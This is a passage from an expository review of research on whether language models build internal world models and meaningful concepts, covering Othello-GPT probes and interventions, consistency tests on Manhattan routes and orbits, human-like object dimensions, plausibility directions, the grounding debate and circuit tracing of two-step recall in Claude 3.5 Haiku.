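Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes could recover the board when each disc was labelled "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy. Earlier linear probes for colour had reached only about 75%, which had suggested that the network stored the board in some complicated form.

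The reason is a matter of simple algebra. Let $c$ be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, let $t$ be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and let $m$ be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then

$$c = m \times t$$

A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, so it can't multiply $m$ and $t$ to recover the colour if the network stores them along separate directions. A probe with a hidden layer can solve this XOR problem, which explains why those probes succeeded. The relative labels also suit the game because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players.

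With the right labels, editing the board became much simpler. In the example above, White is to move, so turning D5 white means changing it from "yours" to "mine". Nanda and colleagues did this by adding the probe's "mine" direction to the activations at every layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, a result as good as the earlier method's. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with 0.02 errors.

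Researchers have also begun to separate the components of a model's ability to track an Othello board. The first layer's attention heads already mark which squares players have used, so a probe can tell empty from occupied squares 98.9% of the time. Some heads attend only to one player's moves. A separate direction in the model's activations marks the discs that the latest move flipped.

From about the thirtieth move onwards, the model often got the legal moves right before the layer where the board became readable, which doesn't fit the idea that it works out the board first and then the moves. Nanda and colleagues suspect a shortcut, since few squares are empty late in the game and many of those are legal. Yet editing the model's representation of the board still changed late-game predictions as expected (0.112 errors, against 1.988 without the edit). The model seems to have more than one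 way of finding legal moves, and only some of them use the board.

### Rules, neurons and several games at once

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, studied how the model works out moves from the board. For each neuron they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how strongly the neuron would respond. In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in response for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A typical rule is that one square is empty, the next along a diagonal is "yours" and the one after that is "mine", which makes a move on the empty square legal.

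Singh and colleagues then disabled the neurons tied to one line through a square. Outside the middle of the board, this cut the square's probability to less than a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of positions where that line made the move legal, compared with 7.9% of positions where a different line did. The neurons are therefore component capabilities in a fairly strict sense, because disabling them harms one kind of legal move more than another. But the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in about two-thirds of the positions where the disabled line made it legal, so they conclude that other mechanisms are also at work.

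The original finding holds well beyond one small network. For *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the same games. When trained on the full synthetic dataset, all of them predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, between 2.8% and 6.2% of the results were wrong. Yuan and Søgaard also found that a linear map could closely align one model's activations with another's. They regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than probes provide. The alignment makes it less likely that the pattern is an artefact of the probe, but models trained on the same games could also share by-products they don't use, so the edits are better evidence that a model uses the pattern.

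Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained each model on two games with different rules. In one variant, a move flips only the outermost two of the enclosed discs, so the same list of moves can be legal in both games but lead to different boards. Directions found by probing for one game's board could edit the other game's board almost as well as that game's own directions, so the models didn't build two separate boards. The two representations differed most on the squares where the rules were most likely to disagree.

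A small circuit in the middle layers determines which game's rules the model applies. Chawla and colleagues tested it on openings that fitted both games, and measured how the model divided its probability between moves legal only in standard Othello and moves legal only in the variant. Without steering, standard Othello's share was 0.48. Steering the circuit in one direction raised the share to 0.68, and steering it in the other cut it to 0.01. Disabling the circuit lowered the model's total probability on legal moves from 99.9% to 96.4%. An ordinary test of legal moves would barely show this damage, even though the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold.

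The model behaved differently when the second game differed more from standard Othello, removing enclosed discs instead of flipping them. Long move lists that fit both games were extremely rare in training. On these lists, the model treated the game as standard Othello from early on, and a probe could read the variant's board with only 67% accuracy, compared with 99% for the standard board. How much a model represents therefore depends partly on how often the distinction mattered in training.

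### What counts as a world model

People who disagree about whether a network has a world model often mean different things by the term. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a definition in terms of internal states. Let $w$ be the state of the world, $\alpha(w)$ the data the network receives about it, and $f_1$ the part of the network that turns those data into activations. The activations contain a world model if

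$$\varphi(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w)))$$

where $\varphi$ is a simple description of the world, such as the state of every square, and $g$ is a simple function, such as a linear probe, that reads this description from the activations. The demand for simplicity keeps $g$ from doing the work itself, as a flexible probe can.

They add that the network has *learned* the world model only if no equally simple function could read the same description directly from the input. In Othello, a square is occupied if its token appears in the move list, so a linear function of the input can already tell empty from occupied squares, and finding that distinction inside the network proves little. No such function can tell whose disc is on a square, because that depends on the whole history of flips. The same problem arises on a larger scale in language models. Simple counts of which words occur together already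 contain a rough linear map of relations such as country and capital, so a map of these relations inside a language model may already have been in its data.

Under this definition, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg exclude programs that, like Block's machine, look up every answer in a table, even if their behaviour is perfect. They contrast their approach with that of *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which defines success entirely by what a model accepts and rejects.

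### Same state, same continuations

Vafa and colleagues consider worlds that have a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A model has recovered such a world if, after any valid sequence $s$, the continuations it accepts are exactly those the world allows:

$$L^{\text{model}}(s) = L^{\text{world}}(q(s))$$

Here $q(s)$ is the state that $s$ leads to, and each $L$ is a set of continuations. In practice a model gives every continuation some probability, so a continuation counts as accepted if the model gives each step a probability above 1%.

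This definition has two testable consequences, which a toy game illustrates. Players drop discs into two columns that each hold three, so the state is the number of discs in each column.

- The sequences 1-2 and 2-1 both put one disc in each column. A model should accept the same continuations after either. Vafa and colleagues call this compression.
- The sequence 1-1 puts two discs in column 1, while 1-2 puts one in each. Either column is a legal next move in both cases, so a test of single moves can't separate these states. But the continuation 1-1 is legal only in the second, because in the first it would put a fourth disc in column 1. A model should tell the two apart, which they call distinction.

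A model that always picks a column at random passes the first test perfectly but fails the second. It would also do well on a test of single moves if the columns were tall, even though it does not track the board. Vafa and colleagues calculate that with seven columns that each hold a thousand discs, a random choice is legal in more than 99% of states.

### A map of Manhattan

They applied the tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. The street network had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes computed after randomly changing each street's length, and one from random routes. Given new pairs of start and end points, the first model found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Linear probes identified the current intersection from the models' activations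 with 91% to 99% accuracy.

The table also includes the two Othello models, which Vafa and colleagues tested in the same way. In the distinction test, precision measures what share of the differences a model draws between two states are real, and recall measures what share of the real differences the model draws. The legal-move figures for Othello come from Li, Hopkins and colleagues.

| Training data | Top prediction legal | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
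|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Manhattan, altered street lengths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Manhattan, random routes | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The compression test is very strict because it samples 30 continuations for each pair of sequences and gives the pair a score of 0 if there is a single disagreement. If those continuations contain 1,400 turns in all, a model that gets one turn in 2,000 wrong at random will fail about half the pairs. So a score of 0.50 might reflect only rare errors.

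Vafa and colleagues showed that the random-route model's errors are not just random slips. They tried to draw the street map implied by the model's directions, adding a new street only where no real one fitted. The result included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have to pass above others. When they instead used correct routes, randomly corrupted at the model's error rate, the map was much closer to Manhattan.

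A second worry is that the 1% threshold counts bad moves as illegal ones. A model trained on shortest routes may give almost no probability to a legal but wasteful turn, as may a model trained on championship games to a legal but foolish move. This could account for some of the low recall. It less easily explains the results when the researchers forced the models off their chosen routes. Replacing 1% of turns with random legal ones cut the shortest-route model's valid journeys from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% cut them to 8%. The random-route model still completed 97% of its journeys when half of the turns were replaced, even though its map was impossible. In Othello, replacing 10% of moves at random left the championship model with 5% valid games and the synthetic model with 97%.

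### Orbits without gravity

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions to test whether it would also progress from predicting orbits to representing the force that explains them. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

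They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The true law is $F \propto m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. The same search found the right law when a model had direct access to masses, positions and velocities.

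Their general method is to give a model many small new tasks that depend only on the state of the world, and to see how it extends them to new cases. In Othello, they gave each board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained the model further on some of the labels. A model that relies on the board should then give the same answer for two move lists that lead to the same board, and often give different answers for different boards. On these two measures, where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 and 0.62. One that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so the earlier Othello training had not helped. The trained models tended to treat boards alike when they allowed the same next moves. When researchers trained a model to output the whole board, the board it produced often had some squares wrong but still allowed the correct next moves, so the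 model had recovered "enough of" the board for its original task.

The random labels make this test hard to interpret. There is no reason to expect a model that represents each square separately to easily learn an arbitrary label for the whole board. Its activations also carry other information, such as the latest move, which further training can use. A low score shows that the model doesn't readily learn new tasks from the board alone, but the model may still use the board in its original task.

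Internal analysis helped to explain the failure on orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examined the same orbit model and found that it had a poor map of space. The model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and even tokens for neighbouring positions began training with unrelated vectors. After training, the best linear readout accounted for only 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. A model with such a map can't work out distances accurately, and the force depends on distance.

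Liu and colleagues then trained models on numerical coordinates instead, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors wouldn't build up. When a model received 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it received only two, the probes scored about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. The first kind of model is closer to Kepler's account of orbits and the second to Newton's, and the first predicted orbits more accurately. So a model can lack Newton's law and still represent something true and general about orbits. This evidence comes only from probes. Nobody has yet edited the representation of the ellipse in such a model to see whether the predicted orbit changes with it.

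### Whether the findings conflict

For the most part they don't, and the two Othello models show why. Probe accuracy is an average over squares. An error rate of 9.4% per square, the best that Li, Hopkins and colleagues got from the championship model, means about six wrong squares on every board, and a model with six wrong squares should fail a test of whole boards. The best probes on the synthetic model misread about one square in every four boards, and that model passes. A 91% accurate probe for the current intersection in Manhattan likewise leaves plenty of room for an impossible map. (Some of these errors may belong to the probes rather than the models.)

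The consistency tests follow the consequences of a state over many steps, so they revealed faults that probes and single-move tests had missed. They couldn't have shown that Othello-GPT stores discs as "mine" and "yours", that separate neurons handle separate lines, or that it sometimes finds late-game moves by another method. Those findings needed interventions. No one has reported comparable interventions on the Manhattan models, so it is unknown whether their predictions depend on the location that probes can read.

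The sharpest disagreement is between two behavioural tests. Transformers trained on synthetic Othello games score almost perfectly on a test of which moves are legal next, but do no better than untrained ones when they must learn arbitrary new facts about boards. A model can represent the board accurately enough to produce legal moves, and demonstrably use that representation, without being able to use it easily for other purposes.

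## Concepts of objects and events

An Othello board has one correct description, so researchers can check a model's internal representation of the board square by square. A concept such as *bird* has no single correct description to check against, so researchers mostly measure semantic richness by comparing models with people. They test whether both treat the same things as similar and the same events as possible.

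### Odd-one-out choices

In an odd-one-out test, a person or model sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *VICE* (2022), a paper on analysing such choices, uses the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Picking the flamingo means judging the suit and the car to be the most similar pair. The third object provides the context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which go together when the third object is a table, but perhaps not when it is wine.

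A similarity model turns many such choices into dimensions. It gives each object a list of numbers, none of them negative, that state how strongly the object has each of several properties. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists: multiply their values on each dimension, then add up the results. If $x_i$, $x_j$ and $x_k$ are the lists for three objects, the probability that $k$ is the odd one out is

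$$P(k) = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}$$

Suppose there are only three dimensions, with these invented values:

| Object | Man-made | Animal | Colourful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flamingo | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Car | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The dot product is 2 for the suit and the car, 0.5 for the flamingo and the car, and 0 for the suit and the flamingo. The formula then gives the flamingo a 74% probability of being the odd one out, the suit 16% and the car 10%. The flamingo's high value for "animal" does not affect the result, because neither of the other objects is an animal. If a heron with the values 0, 2 and 0 replaces the car, the suit's probability rises to 96%.

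In a real study the values start out random, and a program adjusts them to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It also penalises large values, which pushes most of them to zero. People label the dimensions only afterwards, by looking at the objects with the highest values on each.

### Sixty-six dimensions

Du, Fu and colleagues gave this test to two models in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024). OpenAI's GPT-3.5 read short descriptions of the objects, and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 saw photographs. The 1,854 objects can form 1.06 billion triplets. The researchers used 4.7 million of them, as many as an earlier study had collected from 12,340 people. They kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the 66 already found for people, and further dimensions hardly improved the predictions.

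Most of the dimensions were easy to label. All three sets included animals, food and vehicles. GPT-3.5's set had separate dimensions for frozen treats and hot drinks, but lacked the human set's dimensions for red, white and tubular.

| Source of the choices | Accuracy in predicting new choices | Highest possible accuracy | Dimensions needed per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% | 3 to 8 |
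| Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | 63.4% | 73.8% | 2 to 10 |
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% | 7 to 13 |

Guessing would score 33.3%. The highest possible accuracy is below 100% because the same triplet sometimes gets different answers. The last column gives the number of dimensions that preserve 95% to 99% of the predictive performance. This number is higher for people, so their choices seem to draw on more properties of each object than either model's do.

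These accuracies measure how well each set of dimensions predicts further choices from the same source, not how closely the models resemble people. When the models' dimensions were compared with human ones, 31 of GPT-3.5's 66 dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension.

Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with brain scans of four people who had looked at photographs of natural scenes. The scenes weren't among the 1,854 objects, so the researchers used CLIP, a model that links images with text, to estimate each scene's value on every dimension. They then tested whether scenes with similar values produced similar brain activity. GPT-3.5's dimensions matched the brain activity about 60% as well as the human dimensions did, and Gemini's about 85% as well. Some of this match may come from CLIP, which supplied all the values, but CLIP can't explain all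 of it, since Gemini's dimensions did better than dimensions derived from CLIP alone.

The 66 dimensions come from behaviour alone, so only separate evidence can show whether they match anything inside the models. Outsiders can't inspect activations in GPT-3.5 and Gemini, which are closed models, so Du and colleagues checked two open ones. Similarities inferred from choices correlated at 0.55 with similarities between activations in Llama 3.1, and at 0.38 in Qwen2-VL. These figures may understate the link, because the researchers took activations from a single layer, and in Qwen2-VL from the part that processes images.

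Behaviour was more informative in a larger comparison, *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026), which ran more than 17.5 million trials on eight models with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Forced choices between words matched the models' activations much better than free association did. The choices also helped to predict how similar the activations would be for words left out of the analysis, beyond what word statistics and the other models could predict. The choice of test also affects how closely a model's similarity judgements match people's. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), similarities based on a model's lists of object features accounted for 78% of the variation in similarities from people's odd-one-out choices, while those based on the model's direct ratings of pairs accounted for 14%.

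### Categories inside models

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, began with the models' internal representations. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories from three 1970s psychology studies in which people had rated how typical each item was of its category. An orange, for example, is a more typical fruit than a squash. They recorded the vectors that more than 40 models produce for these words, then used the standard k-means algorithm to sort the vectors into as many groups as there were human categories.

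Agreement between the groups and the human categories was measured with a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groups. The models' first-layer vectors averaged about 0.45, and their best layers about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters (adjustable weights), scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it, scored about as well as the large models. Much of the category structure must therefore be available from simple word statistics, so finding it inside a large model is weak evidence that the model represents anything beyond those statistics.

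The models did worse within categories. If a model represents typicality as closeness to the category, its vector for "robin" should be nearer than its vector for "penguin" to its vector for "bird". The correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most models, and BERT's was 0.38. The layers that grouped items best were worse at typicality than the first layer.

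Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress concepts at the cost of semantic richness. Their main support is a score that adds two costs:

$$L = I(X;C) + \beta D$$

$I(X;C)$ is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is. Eight items in two groups of four give 1 bit, and the same items in four pairs give 2. $D$ is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group, and $\beta$ sets the balance between $I(X;C)$ and $D$. A low $L$ means few, compact groups. The k-means groups had a lower $L$ than the human categories in every comparison.

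This comparison favours the k-means groups, though, because it scores groups by distances between the models' own vectors, and k-means chooses its groups to keep those distances small. Human categories would score worse under almost any model whose geometry differed from theirs, even one that had lost no detail. The typicality result is better evidence, but the closeness of two whole vectors depends on everything they encode, so the bias towards simple properties that Lampinen, Chan and Hermann found could hide typicality here.

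### Counting directions

Another approach is to count how many independent directions a model's vectors vary along. The participation ratio does this while giving little weight to directions with hardly any variation:

$$PR = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_d)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \dots + \lambda_d^2}$$

Each $\lambda$ is the variance along one of $d$ perpendicular directions, chosen so that variation along one is uncorrelated with variation along the others. If four directions have variances of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the ratio is 100/42, or about 2.4. Four equal variances would give 4, and a single non-zero variance would give 1. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that a related measure, effective rank, is more sensitive than this ratio to the many directions with little variation.

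*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) applied the ratio to the 768-number vectors that each layer of a transformer assigns to tokens. In successful training runs, the first five layers averaged between 98 and 107 effective directions. In two failed runs, one layer fell to 2.2 and 1.1 respectively, which means it had lost almost all its distinctions.

A high value is harder to interpret, because adding enough random noise in every direction would push the ratio towards 768 without adding any meaning. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) found that the dimensionality of activations followed the superficial complexity of the input even when shuffling the words had made the text incoherent. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that shuffling raises the dimension measured across the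 tokens of one prompt, whereas earlier work found that it lowers the dimension measured across many prompts. More dimensions may mean more concepts or just more disorder, so researchers also need to test for particular distinctions.

### Possible, impossible and nonsensical events

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, tested whether activations distinguish events that are commonplace (chilling a drink with ice), unlikely (with snow), impossible (with fire) and nonsensical (with yesterday). Impossible and nonsensical events differ in more than likelihood, since *Shades of Zero* (2025) found that people readily tell them apart despite rating both as having almost no chance of happening.

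For each pair of categories, the researchers fed a model many matched sentence pairs and recorded its activations at the final full stop of each sentence. They subtracted one sentence's activations from the other's and averaged the differences to get a direction from one category to the other. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activations extended further along that direction.

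They then tried these directions on other kinds of sentences. The original impossible events broke laws of physics, but the new ones included a baby about to be born with wings. Some nonsensical sentences, such as "The laptop bought the teacher", used the same words as sensible ones, such as "The teacher bought the laptop". To tell these apart, a model has to combine the words' meanings with their roles. This bears on how contents affect one another, a part of semantic richness that similarity tests mostly miss.

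In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions classified events at least as well as the probability the model gave to the sentence. Smaller models did clearly worse. But four of the six smaller models were versions of the old GPT-2, so the threshold may partly reflect better training in the larger models. The distinctions appeared in a consistent order as models grew, as training went on and from one layer to the next. Models first separated nonsense from everything else, then commonplace events from impossible ones, then commonplace from unlikely, and finally unlikely from impossible. Accuracy on that last and hardest distinction was roughly 85%, according to *How AI “Brain States” Decode Reality* in Neuroscience News.

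People disagree about borderline events, and Lepori and colleagues tested whether activations reflect this. They fitted a simple statistical model to predict, from a sentence's position along three of the directions, what share of people would choose each answer. Each prediction was for a sentence left out of the fitting. These examples come from Gemma 2 9B:

| "Someone is about to..." | People who said it was possible | Predicted from activations | Predicted from sentence probability |
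|---|---|---|---|
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Across the full datasets, the activations also predicted people's answers better than sentence probability did. The percentages come from a statistical model fitted to human answers. They show that the activations contain graded information about plausibility, but the 67% for staying awake for five days is not how often Gemma itself would classify that as possible.

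The evidence that models use this information is weaker. Lepori and colleagues report preliminary success in steering what models write with these directions. This is early evidence for Harding's second condition, but it doesn't establish how much a model normally relies on these directions when it judges whether something could happen.

### The grounding objection

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that words mean anything to the models. A child learns "flower" partly by seeing and smelling flowers, while a language model learns it only from other words. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment, which Lyre (2024) recounts in *Understanding AI*. Two people stranded on separate islands talk through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their messages perfectly. It has never seen anything they talk about, so Bender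 and Koller say it will never grasp what they mean.

Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, gives the scepticism a form that experiments can address. She takes no position on whether understanding requires a body. Her requirement, the Functioning Criterion, is that what a system's states mean must help to explain how the system works and what it does. She argues that language models probably fail it. People use words meaningfully, so the placement of words in text correlates with their meaning. A model that learns the placement will produce sensible text without itself working with meanings. She calls this the Statistical Hypothesis and answers three replies:

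- **Meaning best explains the models' success.** Titus answers that training optimises models to predict text from statistics, so the statistics are the more plausible explanation.
- **Sensitivity to word statistics simply is sensitivity to meaning.** She answers that this confuses a useful way of modelling meaning with meaning itself, and would make people badly mistaken about their own understanding.
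- **Models become sensitive to meaning as a way of predicting well.** She finds this the most interesting reply and accepts that interventions could support it, but considers the evidence from an experiment on BERT too weak.

Her first answer relies too heavily on how the models were trained. Othello-GPT was also trained only to predict the next token, yet interventions showed that it uses a representation of the board. That example supports the third reply, although a board game is far simpler than ordinary language. The plausibility directions give the reply some support in language, since they separate events that sentence probability does not. But to meet her criterion, researchers would have to show that such states regularly drive what models write.

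Others think the dispute runs together two kinds of meaning. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, separates inferential meaning, which relates expressions to one another, from referential meaning, which relates them to things. Knowing that anyone who buys a car buys a vehicle is inferential. Picking out actual cars is referential. He finds five positions in the literature:

| Position | Inferential meaning | Referential meaning |
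|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No |
| Inference only | Yes | No |
| Internal mapping | Yes | Yes, because the structure of a model's representations matches the structure of what they represent |
| Communicative chains | Yes | Yes, because a model inherits its words from people who used them to refer |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only after training on human feedback |

Søgaard defends a sixth position, that all language models have both kinds of meaning and that reference can come from internal structure or from communicative chains. He thinks internal structure suits colour words and communicative chains suit proper names.

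Against the syntax-only view, he argues that models handle new inferences and are too small to have memorised most of their training text. In support of internal mapping, he points out that researchers can align the word vectors of two languages, and so extract a dictionary, without any example translations. He admits that this supports only what he calls weak reference, a relation to other representations of the world rather than to the world itself. The alignment may not show even weak reference, because people who speak different languages draw similar inferences about cars and vehicles, and this shared inferential structure alone might be enough to align the vectors.

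Søgaard objects to the chatbots-only view because feedback training might leave a model's weights unchanged. One of two identical models would then refer to things and the other would not, which he finds absurd. But a perfect forgery can be physically identical to a banknote and still not be money, because of where it came from. Anyone who thinks reference also depends on history can accept that identical models differ in this way. It also follows that internal analysis can't show whether a model refers through communicative chains, since the relevant facts lie outside the model.

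### Touch, smell and movement

If text alone leaves gaps in a model's concepts, they should be largest for features that people learn through their bodies. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,442 words on scales that people had already used. Seven scales, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to imagine, didn't ask directly about bodily experience. Six covered senses such as smell and touch, and five covered actions with parts of the body such as the hands or feet.

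For each model and scale, the researchers tested whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table counts the cases in which they found no evidence that it did.

| Kind of feature | Human-level agreement, all four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

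All the sensory and motor matches came from GPT-4. Its developers trained it on images as well as text, and its advantage over the text-only GPT-3.5 was greatest on scales closely related to vision. The strength of a scale's relation to vision explained about 70% of the variation in that advantage, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's advantage over the text-only PaLM. These pairs of models also differ in other ways, so training on images may not be the whole cause.

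Matching the level of agreement between two people is easier than it sounds, because one person's ratings are noisy. A model that gives typical answers can agree with an individual better than another individual does, as GPT-4 did for touch and vision. This makes it more striking that the other three models fell short on every sensory and motor scale, although all four models are now several generations old.

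The results suggest that text carries a lot of information about how people feel about words and imagine what they stand for. A model trained on text can therefore learn part of what people know about a concept, but not necessarily everything they know through their bodies. Xu and colleagues suggest that writers may seldom describe movements in enough detail, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. Their data don't separate the two explanations.

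They also don't settle the grounding objection, because the ratings are behaviour. Even a perfect match would leave Titus's question about inner workings open, and a poor match might mean only that a model expresses badly what it represents. A mismatch in sensory detail doesn't show that a word lacks meaning, since people born blind can have colour concepts much like those of sighted people. Internal analysis could narrow the question by testing whether a model's activations for "kick" and "throw" distinguish the leg from the arm, and whether swapping leg and arm in those activations changes what the model writes about someone with a broken leg.

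## Two-step recall and planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used circuit tracing to test how representations affect one another inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*.

### How circuit tracing works

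Single neurons in a language model often respond to many unrelated things, so a chain of neurons is hard to interpret. Circuit tracing replaces the neurons with features. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the outputs of the model's MLPs from their inputs. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active at each token.

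To explain one answer, the researchers take these steps:

1. They run the prompt through the original model and record where each attention head attends.
2. They build a substitute model that keeps those attention patterns but uses the transcoder's features in place of the MLPs. Wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output, they add the missing amount as an "error node". The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.
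3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and draw the contributions as a graph.
4. They remove the weakest parts of the graph, then group features with related meanings by hand and label the groups.
5. They strengthen or suppress groups in the original model and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

Because the attention patterns stay fixed, the contributions in step 3 simply add up:

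$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $h_t$ is the total input to feature $t$, $a_s$ is the strength of an earlier feature or other source, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of its connection to $t$. For example, a "Texas" feature with a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 towards a feature that promotes the word "Austin" would add 2 to that feature's input. The graph describes only the substitute, which could reach the same answer in a different way than Claude does, so the evidence about Claude itself comes from step 5.

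### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have reached this answer either by working out the state and then its capital, or by relying on an association between Dallas and Austin in its training text.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes names of capitals in general. The Texas features and the "say a capital" group both activate features that promote "Austin".

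Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one group of features at a time in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model no longer answered with a capital. Finding the state and recognising that the question asks for a capital therefore look like separate capabilities. Some of the effects on other features follow automatically from how the researchers intervene, so they give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

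They then ran the same question with Oakland instead of Dallas and recorded the features for California. When they replaced the intermediate step in the Dallas prompt, by suppressing the Texas features and activating the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this answer. The model combined the request for a capital with whichever state its activations represented, even though the prompt still contained "Dallas". This meets Harding's condition that the system uses the information. The inserted state is also wrong for the prompt, and the answer matches that wrong state. Replacing Texas with places that aren't US states sometimes took a stronger intervention, perhaps because their features fit less naturally into this circuit.

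The graph also contains direct links from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas. The swap shows that the Texas route can determine the answer, but it doesn't measure how much the direct links normally contribute. These links may be partly an artefact of the cross-layer transcoder, which can compress work done over several layers into one link. On a prompt about Copenhagen, transcoders restricted to single layers showed a path of seven links between Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into its first layer.

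Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that language models typically use parallel routes of uneven reliability, and Lindsey and colleagues also found such routes when the model adds numbers. Other signals can outweigh a sound route on some questions, so one correct answer to the Dallas question is weak evidence of how well a model combines facts in general.

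### Two-step questions without written reasoning

Researchers measure that ability with many two-step questions, and check separately that the model knows each fact. The model has to answer immediately, because writing out the intermediate answer would split the question into two easy ones.

*ImplicitHop* (2026) tested three large models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, with their written reasoning switched off, and reports that they correctly answered only 37% to 64% of two-step questions from memory, although they could recall each fact involved. For chains of four or more steps, accuracy was at most 12%. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains, all three models scored at least 94% on chains of up to three steps. So they can combine facts, but much less reliably when they also have to recall them.

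Small models often complete only the first step of a two-step question. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters on 20 such questions. The models recalled nearly all the individual facts but answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions correctly. Their typical error was to give the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

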